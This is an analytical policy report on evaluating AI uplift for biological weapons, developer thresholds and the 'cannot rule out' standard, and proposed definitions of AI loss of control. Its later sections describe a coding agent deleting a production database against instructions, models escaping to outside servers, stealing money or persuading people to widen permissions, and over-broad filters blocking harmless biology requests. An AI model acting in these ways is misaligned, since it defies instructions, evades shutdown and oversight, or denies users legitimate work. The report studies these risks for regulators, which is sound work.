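The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis of Hong's transcripts and notebooks by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. It looks closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable way of joining them before starting any practical work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, so poor bench work seemed to explain the other failures.

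The notebooks are evidence against that explanation. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%, about double the original figure. This may overstate how well the others would have done with correct advice, since people who plan carefully may also be more careful in their lab work. Even so, it suggests that much of the failure came from a computing problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The newer models also handle badly written questions better.

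Some of the difficulty is physical. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes skill as often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. The participants in this pilot study were staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. In Hong's study, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show physical technique.

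The strength of that barrier is disputed. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience. Hong's data give this some support. The researchers had expected the cell task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or an AI model. Most participants failed the other core tasks, though, and wrong advice contributed to the failures on at least one of them. The trial is therefore poor evidence that a lack of manual skill will stop novices.

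Laboratory work also requires decisions that written tests rarely include. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agent met 40.8% of the criteria for a good decision. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, but a novice is unlikely to be able to supply that hint. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests that use charts and images from published papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary results.

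Long procedures make all these problems worse, because a person has to get through every stage. In a hypothetical five-stage procedure, a novice with an independent 60% chance of passing each stage has about an 8% chance of completing all five. If a model raises the chance of passing one stage to 95%, the overall chance rises only to 12%. If it instead raises every stage to 70%, the overall chance more than doubles, to 17%. A model that scores very highly on one kind of question may therefore make little difference overall, while improvements too small for a trial to detect at each stage can add up to a large one.

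### The choices that decide the result

Two competent teams could test the same model and report very different uplift. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, says regulators cannot easily compare developers' biological evaluations, partly because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

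The choice of participants probably matters most. Hong's trial studied novices, who have the most to learn but may be furthest from success. A trained biologist can ask better questions and spot bad answers, so a model that gives novices no measurable help might still help specialists a great deal. METR's post calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now, though it acknowledges that they will be harder to run. There are fewer experts to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the task is to do something new. Participants' skill with AI matters too, and four hours of general training may not make them as skilled as a determined attacker.

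Comparing AI users with an internet-only control group can measure what AI as a whole has added, but that baseline is less realistic in 2026, when Hong and colleagues would have to block even more of the ordinary web to keep AI out. To measure what one new model adds to existing ones, researchers would have to give the control group last year's model. The expected difference between the groups would be smaller, so the trial would need more participants.

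A time limit can hide or create an apparent effect of AI. Hong's participants had eight weeks, could work only during sessions, and were not allowed to study at home, whereas an attacker can continue until money or patience runs out. If AI mainly makes people faster, it will look very useful under a tight deadline and much less useful when everyone has time to finish. The full core sequence is so hard that the deadline may instead have stopped people in both groups who would have succeeded with a few more months.

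Whether a trial should switch off a model's safeguards depends on what the regulator wants to know. Hong's participants used models without safety filters, which is the right choice for measuring capability and for estimating what would happen if the filters failed. But the result would overstate how much the public product helps someone who cannot get past its refusals. A company that tests with the filters on and reports low uplift has measured the model and the filters together, so its result would no longer apply if someone stole the model or bypassed the filters.

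The choice of substitute task is the hardest part of the design to check. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and made sure that the products of the separate tasks could not be combined into anything dangerous. A regulator must therefore judge how closely success at the substitute task tracks success at the dangerous work it represents. Supplying the materials probably made success more likely in both groups, and it removed an obstacle that a model might have helped with. The substitute task could therefore understate or overstate the uplift, and a larger sample would not show which.

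GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting biological uplift, which would at least make these choices visible. The format would be most useful if it required the success rate in each group as well as the ratio between them. Readers can't easily compare "four times as accurate" with "no significant difference" until they know who took part, what they attempted and how many succeeded.

### Whether trials can keep up

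Laboratory trials come closer than any other method to measuring what the law covers. The European code covers lower barriers to entry, and a trial tests whether people can overcome one of those barriers. Trials can also correct expert opinion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict Hong's results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%.

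Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3% before respondents saw Hong's results and 0.2% afterwards. It rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it. These are very uncertain opinions, but they are a rare attempt to estimate a probability of harm from an uplift figure. They suggest that informed people would not expect a fivefold rise in laboratory success to produce a fivefold rise in risk, presumably because an attack also depends on things that AI models don't provide.

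The main objection to these trials is that they are slow. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while Hong's trial was running, and a team of four had worked on it for more than a year. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The laboratory phase alone took about twice the 20 business days that the European code suggests as a minimum for most evaluations. By the time a regulator reads a trial's results, many people have stopped using the models it tested.

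A laboratory trial can cost less than a written test. METR puts the cost of the Hong trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another leading set of biology questions. A written test can be reused on later models, but METR points out that models now beat most new tests within months. At the Hong trial's average cost per person, a trial with 870 participants would cost nearly $11 million. The largest AI companies could afford that, but finding 870 novices and enough laboratory space for them would be difficult.

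METR proposes that researchers run trials perhaps twice a year rather than for every release, test several models together, and use the results to check the cheaper tests that companies run in between. This seems the most practical answer to the timing problem. However, a single trial provides only one point of comparison between scores on written tests and laboratory success, and Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that the relationship has already changed. A company would need several more trials, with similar tasks and baselines, before it could use a test score to predict uplift with any confidence.

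The proposal also depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake after release. If a trial finds high uplift three months after release, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but one that has published the model's parameters can do neither. METR accepts that its schedule would not work for such releases, or wherever a few months of added risk would be intolerable. In those cases, the developer would have to obtain the laboratory evidence before release, or decide based on written tests and leave a much wider safety margin.

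## Company thresholds for weapons uplift and the "cannot rule out" standard

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has run a laboratory trial on it. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had promised stronger safeguards for any model that crossed a threshold for weapons uplift, but it could not tell from its tests whether the new model had done so. It applied the safeguards anyway. OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, and both companies have used the same reasoning for later models.

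### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the level of protection a model needs according to its abilities. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the relevant threshold, CBRN-3, as the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific or technical training in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

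Anthropic had judged its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below this threshold. But that model had improved on some of the harmless proxy tasks for weapons work, so Anthropic decided to protect its next leading model more heavily even if it had not yet found this necessary. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded only that it "could not rule out" the need for stronger protection, not that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It judged that a smaller new model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not come close to the threshold, so the standard still distinguished between models.

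The added protections include filters that block dangerous questions and answers in real time, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. At first the filters covered only biological weapons. They are meant to stop long, repeated assistance rather than single facts that anyone can look up, because the experts Anthropic consulted thought most of the danger came from help with slow work that often fails.

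It is unclear whether Anthropic's own policy required it to apply the higher standard to Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's announcement of the decision, says the policy requires that standard whenever the company has "not yet determined" that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, but also describes the decision as one the policy merely allows. The difference matters because a company can drop a voluntary precaution whenever it likes. If the safeguards were compulsory, Anthropic would have to establish that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold before dropping them.

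### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks with software tools. OpenAI treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, defines as being able to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this.

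On questions about correcting faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the median expert. On virology troubleshooting, it did no better than the earlier models, though all of them beat the human average of 40%. SecureBio also gave the agent ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model usually failed them. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

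Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version without safeguards. They thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work. Most of the benefit they identified would therefore go to people with more experience than the novices in OpenAI's threshold.

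OpenAI argued mainly that small gains had added up. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and each new gain looked minor by itself. Suppose each release adds two points on a scale where the tests have a margin of error of five. Comparing each model with the previous one would not show a crossing, yet after a few releases the models would be well past the line. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without comprehensive safeguards. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the classification as an example for other developers. OpenAI's *GPT-5* repeats the classification in almost the same words for the company's next flagship model.

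### Who has to prove what

The "cannot rule out" standard changes the burden of proof. In a hypothetical case, a company will add safeguards if a model lets at least 20% of novices complete some task, and a trial puts the true figure between 8% and 30%. If the company required proof of danger, it would do nothing, because the figure could be 8%. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, it adds the safeguards because the figure could be 30%, and it can remove them only when better evidence brings the upper limit below 20%.

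The two rules also give developers different incentives for testing. When someone has to prove danger, a developer benefits from a small or careless trial because the results are too uncertain to prove anything. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the developer has to pay for safeguards if the results are that uncertain, and it is the party best placed to reduce the uncertainty. The Hong trial, for example, could not exclude a doubling of novices' success. A company could cite it as a reason to go without safeguards under the first rule but not under the second, at least if a doubling was the effect the company had resolved to prevent.

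However, no test can rule out a danger completely, so the rule needs a standard of confidence, and Anthropic has not given one. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* used for the Opus 4 decision let a model keep the lower protections if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The first version, from 2023, had included a sixfold buffer. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and it removed the number in October 2024, saying that the science could not support a precise figure.

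The rule also stops distinguishing between models once all of them do well on the tests, as had happened in biology by February 2026. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its policy, called the result a "zone of ambiguity", in which it could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. It added that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

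When a developer cannot rule out that its model provides weapons uplift, safety depends on its safeguards, and the developer has to show that they are good enough. There is even less agreement about what would prove this than about what would prove a model harmless. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report published by GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare between models.

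Precautionary safeguards also block some legitimate requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. The model still refuses work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for either medicine or an attack. A reduction that large suggests the original filters were much too broad, but it does not show how many dangerous requests the narrower ones miss.

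### The wordings compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. Anthropic's system cards call these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. The table compares them with Anthropic's 2025 wording and two other companies' 2025 thresholds.

| Threshold | Who gets help | How much help | Scale of harm | What the company does |
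|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (May 2025) | People with basic STEM backgrounds | "Significantly assist" in obtaining, producing or deploying | Any CBRN weapon | Adds filters, monitoring and stronger security |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (July 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" create or obtain, and deploy | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Keeps protections at least as strong as those of May 2025 |
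| Anthropic, CB-2 (July 2026) | A well-resourced team | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extends those protections to more uses and advises policymakers on specific threats |
| OpenAI, High (July 2025) | A novice | "Meaningfully help" | "Severe biological harm" | Adds filters, monitoring and expert review of suspicious requests |
| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in set scenarios | Additional expected harm at a severe scale | Reviews the case for safety before general release |

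*AI and biological risk*, a forecasting post, treats OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CBRN-3 as the same level. They are close, but someone with an undergraduate degree in chemistry has the basic STEM background in Anthropic's threshold and may not be a novice under OpenAI's. Neither company has published the success rate at which help would count as "significant" or "meaningful". Of the thresholds in the table, only Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm and therefore includes probability, as the AI Act's definition of risk does.

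Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is narrower than it was in May 2025. It no longer covers radiological or nuclear weapons, and it now requires a potential for catastrophic damage. It also refers to producing "and" deploying a weapon, where the old wording used "or", so read literally, help with production alone would no longer meet it. Anthropic may not have intended this last change, because its 2025 report already used "and" when restating the threshold in the main text.

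The threshold for novel weapons is the most exact of the five. Footnotes describe the team as having, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and say it would otherwise need to recruit from a pool of hundreds of specialists. They also set the baseline as a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. This prevents a developer from calling a new model safe because last year's was equally dangerous. But the comparison will get harder every year, as fewer scientists work without newer models.

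### xAI's answer rate

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose a number instead. Its risk management framework of August 2025 set a limit of fewer than 1 answer in 20 on restricted questions, which are questions on dangerous subjects that the model is supposed to refuse.

Anyone with the questions and access to the model can check this figure, which is an advantage over the word "significantly". But the figure measures how often the finished product refuses, not the model's knowledge or how much its answers would help. A model capable of guiding a novice through every stage of an attack would therefore pass if it refused reliably, and a model that answered the questions would fail even if its answers were all nonsense.

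The limit also provides less protection than it appears to if people can keep asking. If each rephrased request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, and a determined person learns from each refusal. The rate also depends on the question set, so a company can lower it by adding crude requests that any model would refuse.

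### What recent system cards report

For Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes its lower threshold, and that it had "conservatively" treated earlier models as having done so. In the summary, Anthropic states more plainly that Mythos 5.1 has this level of ability. The company also wrote that it may spend less time on the question once the matching safeguards are in place, which saves effort but means outsiders may never learn how far past the threshold a model is.

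The card does include reference scores, but none triggers a safeguard by itself. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, more than two and a half times the expert average of 0.221. From these and its other tests, Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross" the lower threshold.

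The judgement about novel weapons depends more on opinion. Experts scored the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. Anthropic says the model does not cross the threshold because its original ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is poor and it makes errors that only specialists would catch.

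One exercise in the same card fits that conclusion less well. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This is weak evidence that the model can replace scarce expertise, which is the ability the threshold describes. There were only five teams, nobody carried out the plans, and the specialists were not among the world's few leading experts.

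Anthropic therefore did not treat its uncertainty about the higher threshold as equivalent to crossing it. This made less practical difference than it might have, because the company also applied expanded safeguards that restrict access to dual-use biology, much as its policy would require after a crossing. The newest models, released in November, keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one model in two forms, with Fable open to everyone behind biology safeguards and Mythos available to organisations that apply for access.

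OpenAI applies a similar presumption when it scores its tests. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse a test question, and the tester then cannot tell whether it could have answered. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts such refusals as successes in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, on the assumption that the model could have done what it declined to do. This guards against underestimating the model but can inflate its score, so readers need to know the proportion of refusals before they compare that score with another company's.

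### Private thresholds with legal effects

These documents began as voluntary promises, but the European code and SB 53 now give thresholds like theirs legal weight. The code requires signatories to define measurable tiers, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds, but both let the company decide the content. Companies therefore choose wording, including the adverbs in the table, that a legislature would normally choose.

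Anthropic keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its legal duties. In a footnote to the policy, it explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and not as any statute defines it. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers California's law and the European code.

The policy and the compliance framework are not fully separate, because Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card defines the known-weapons threshold once for both, using the words "catastrophic damages". Under SB 53, an attack that kills or seriously injures 51 people is large enough to count as catastrophic. If the phrase has its plain meaning in the compliance framework, as it does in the policy, a model could help with a chemical attack on this scale without reaching the threshold. If it has the statutory meaning there, the same words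 describe two very different levels of harm, and a reader of the card cannot tell which one the tests addressed.

These wordings are also hard to reconcile with the European code, which requires measurable tiers. "Significantly help" is not a measurement, and Anthropic does not treat a measured result, such as a score of 0.80 on a virology task, as the threshold. The AI Office could reasonably ask a signatory which combination of results would have reversed its conclusion.

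### Comparable reports and named responses

GovAI's October 2026 report makes nine recommendations about biological risk under the AI Act. Its five priorities include the standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold, which would let a regulator see in advance what a company will do when a model reaches that threshold.

It would help for companies to name their response to each threshold, even if the threshold stayed vague. If a company said it would filter biology answers at its first tier and offer the model only to vetted laboratories at its second, an inspector could check whether the model was on general sale without settling what "significantly" means. Anthropic's policy comes fairly close to this for known weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company commits to maintaining at least its existing protections against them, whatever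 its competitors do.

GovAI's other priorities are for developers to take further steps after capability tests. It wants them to report how well their safeguards resist misuse, set up procedures for monitoring and escalating biological risks after release, and evaluate "trusted access" programmes, in which vetted customers get a model with fewer restrictions. Evaluations have mostly examined the public product. For a model like Mythos, that leaves out the version most useful to an attacker who poses as a legitimate researcher or steals a customer's login. Some of the recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code.

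McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a reporting standard, STREAM, which they drew up in consultation with 23 experts. It calls for developers to disclose what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decision, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. A common format would show when two companies had drawn different conclusions from similar results, though it would not make their thresholds equal.

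### Flexibility and moving thresholds

Developers argue that fixed thresholds and tests go out of date. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance. It said that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is contained, though Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what makes an argument strong.

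Anthropic also argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Since February 2026 it has therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. The risk of losing ground to less careful developers is a serious argument against pausing alone, but a much weaker one for vague thresholds, because a company can describe exactly when a model becomes dangerous without promising to stop there.

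Critics reply that a flexible promise is hard to break. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the February rewrite broke commitments that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post by a researcher who tracks companies' safety claims, says the security standard OpenAI promises for High models is so vague that no outsider could show the company had failed to meet it.

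The timing of some changes adds to the suspicion. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company applied the third level to Opus 4 without having defined the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic had recorded in its public changelog in March 2025 that it was dropping a commitment of this kind, but this was only two months before the promise would have taken effect.

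The case of novel weapons is more troubling. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the novel-weapons threshold again on 26 May, "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, fell short of the revised threshold, but called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model that fits that description would be hard to place below the March 2025 threshold, but it is easier to place below the revised one, which requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist.

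This does not prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to let the model through. The new wording is more precise, and the ability to replace a rare specialist may well better describe what separates a serious state programme from a successful one. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 the expanded biology safeguards. But when a threshold changes weeks before a borderline result, an outsider cannot tell whether the new one is better or just more convenient. For at least one release after any revision, a developer could report its finding under both the old and new wording. This would take little extra work, since the company has already run the tests, and it would show whether the revision had changed the finding.

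## A proposal to grade loss of control by severity and persistence

Developers word their thresholds for weapons uplift differently but describe roughly the same danger. There is no such agreement about loss of control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition in writing about AI and no usable one in other safety-critical industries.

AI researchers disagree about how capable a system must be before people can lose control of it. Some refer only to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires just a "sufficiently capable machine". They also disagree about whether the loss has to be irreversible. Other industries use the phrase for different events. In car safety it can mean a turning motion that takes a vehicle off the driver's intended path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean either a runaway chain reaction or a missing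 radioactive source. None of these industries has had to define loss of control for a machine that might act to escape it.

Stix and colleagues therefore propose grading events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set off. If a model released a virus, engineers might delete the model within a minute, but the epidemic could go on for years.

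### How they built the scale

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and picked out passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome. They kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including the European code's and the very broad one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate an economic cost. They used that cost to measure both severity and persistence, and proposed three degrees:

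- A **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The line between a Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation and converted costs to a score:

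Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1.4 billion scores 62. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, in which copies of a model steal about $3 billion, scores 64. The four most costly all end in human extinction, which the researchers price at $543.5 trillion, and score almost exactly 100. The other eight scenarios are Bounded.

Some of the estimates are very rough. In one scenario, an AI security system locks staff out of the computers that run hospitals and ports. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost at $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion by imagining that Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria had hit the whole United States. The degree assigned to this scenario is more reliable than the dollar estimate, because both ends of the range are far above $1.4 billion and far below extinction.

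No scenario fell below the line, so Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not cover smaller events, including anything AI had done by the time they wrote. This is weak evidence for a lower limit, because people who write detailed scenarios about future AI tend to write about disasters. The choice of line is also debatable. Stix and colleagues took the highest figure available, but the same government assessment used a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure.

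Measuring severity in money also makes the result depend on the value assigned to a life. For extinction and for one of the pandemics, Stix and colleagues valued each life at $50,000. At that value, an event that did no other damage would have to kill 28,000 people to reach $1.4 billion. At $10 million per life, which is closer to what US regulators use, 140 deaths would be enough. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by counting casualties separately from property damage.

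A more basic problem is that severity and persistence have the same score in every scenario, because both come from one cost estimate. The 12 points therefore lie on a straight line, and a single axis would have given the same information. Stix and colleagues consider severity and persistence roughly equivalent for these scenarios and leave cases where they diverge to later research, although a regulator would need two axes only for those cases.

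### Placing events on the scale

Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's entire production database after someone had told it not to change anything. They class this as a Deviation because the agent disobeyed, but the damage was far below $1.4 billion and people could easily stop the agent.

A model that runs on outside servers for a week is much harder to classify. Suppose it only uses computing time, and the search and clean-up cost $20 million. The event would score about 50, well within the Deviation range, yet a week-long search hardly fits the description "relatively easy to contain". If the model also stole $3 billion, the event would be Bounded. The two cases could look identical on the third day, when officials would have to decide how to respond.

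A permanent loss of control is Strict if it ends in extinction. People could also survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future. Stix and colleagues leave this disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, and list how to quantify it as an open question.

The table compares these grades with two definitions discussed earlier.

| Event | Stix and colleagues | International AI Safety Report, 2025 wording | European code |
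|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a database against instructions | Deviation | Not loss of control | Fits the literal words, but probably too small to be a systemic risk |
| A model runs on outside servers for a week | Deviation or Bounded, depending on the damage | Not loss of control if there was a clear way to stop it | Loss of control, if nobody could reliably shut it down |
| Humanity permanently loses control | Strict if it ends in extinction, otherwise unclear | Loss of control | Loss of control |

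### An outcome and a condition

The International AI Safety Report's requirement that there be "no clear path to regaining control" appears in its 2025 edition. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) cite the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as an example of using "loss of control" to mean a permanent, irrecoverable loss of human oversight. That meaning is stricter than the 2025 wording, because people may later find a path that was not clear at first.

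The difference matters for the model on outside servers. On the third day, there may have been no clear path to regaining control, but once engineers have shut the model down, everyone knows that there was a way. Whether the event met the definition therefore depends on when someone assesses it. Stix and colleagues point out a similar uncertainty about cases in which people could regain control, but only at enormous cost.

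This definition describes an outcome in which a system has got out and people do not know how to get it back. The European code instead refers to the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which people can lose without anything else happening. Suppose a software update disables the shutdown command that is a company's only way to stop a model, and nobody notices for a month because nobody needs to use it. The condition in the code's definition would exist during that month even if the model behaved perfectly.

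The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations expert panel, also defines loss of control as a condition. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the panel's study of the summer's agent break-in, counts control as lost once people cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

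For legal use, the main advantage of a condition is that an inspector can check it before harm occurs, for example by testing whether a shutdown command works. An outcome is a better basis for emergency powers, since a government would not want to declare an emergency over a broken command that an engineer could repair in an hour. The cost scale could likewise help officials judge how serious an event was or choose which scenarios to prepare for, but they cannot use it to check on an ordinary day whether a company is in control of its models.

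### Restricting the setting instead of the model

Stix and colleagues propose preventing harm by restricting a model's deployment context, affordances and permissions, rather than by relying on their scale. The deployment context is where an organisation uses the model and what the model does there. They use "affordance" more narrowly than the first section did, to mean the tools and resources a model can reach, and treat permission to use them separately. For instance, a model might be able to open a social media site but have no permission to post.

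The proposal uses these factors because researchers have not agreed which capabilities would lead to loss of control, or at what level. For example, they disagree about whether a model would have to be able to copy itself. Companies have set thresholds for AI research ability, but these are no substitute for agreed thresholds for loss of control, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind framed its threshold that way. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Google DeepMind's was whether a model had substantially accelerated AI development.

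The deployment context determines how much care is needed. Even among military uses, a model that transcribes old documents poses much less risk than one inside a targeting system. Stix and colleagues treat critical infrastructure, some military uses and AI research itself as high-stakes. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

The worked example is an assistant that manages a person's email. The proposed design gives it access to the internet and the user's files, and permission to delete messages. The assistant does not need the internet to reply to email, so the designer removes that access. Archiving tidies an inbox just as well as deleting and can be undone, so the designer also removes permission to delete. The assistant could leak private documents from the user's files, so the designer limits it to one folder or requires the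 user to approve each message before it is sent.

An inspector could repeat this exercise before anything went wrong, without having to determine the model's goals. Its weakness is that the company defines the task, and therefore which permissions are "necessary". An email assistant needs few permissions, but a model whose task is to "run the servers" could need nearly all of them. The runaway model from the first section might therefore pass the test. Stix and colleagues also expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen permissions over time, and warn that future systems might persuade people to grant more.

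Stix and colleagues predict that this will eventually produce a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a Bounded or Strict loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They argue that something probably will go wrong, since even a perfectly aligned system can malfunction. This argument holds if the chance of a sufficiently serious malfunction never falls close to zero. A constant 1% chance each year would mean a chance of about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. But they do not estimate the annual chance, and a regulator would respond very differently to 1% and to 0.001%.

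### Control as a property of the whole system

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that safety engineers use to study failures of control. The method does not require predicting what a model will do. It treats safety as keeping a whole system within set limits. A controller, such as an engineer, sends commands to a process, receives information about it, and acts according to a mental picture of what it is doing. Control can fail at any point in this loop, even if every part works as its designer intended.

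In the case of the server model, the engineer might not send the stop command because no alarm sounded or because she mistook the copying for a scheduled backup. She might send it too late, or stop the model and then restart it before anyone had found the cause. Her company might refuse to let her stop it because customers would lose service. A test of the model alone would miss most of these failures.

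Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple loop in which people control a system containing AI. They do not claim their framework is the best, and they leave open whether it would work for AI far more capable than people.

Carlucci and colleagues applied related methods to a coding agent inside an AI company. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes that AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit improves on the European code's wording, because even a reliable shutdown command is no use if it takes an hour to work and the model can do its damage in a minute.

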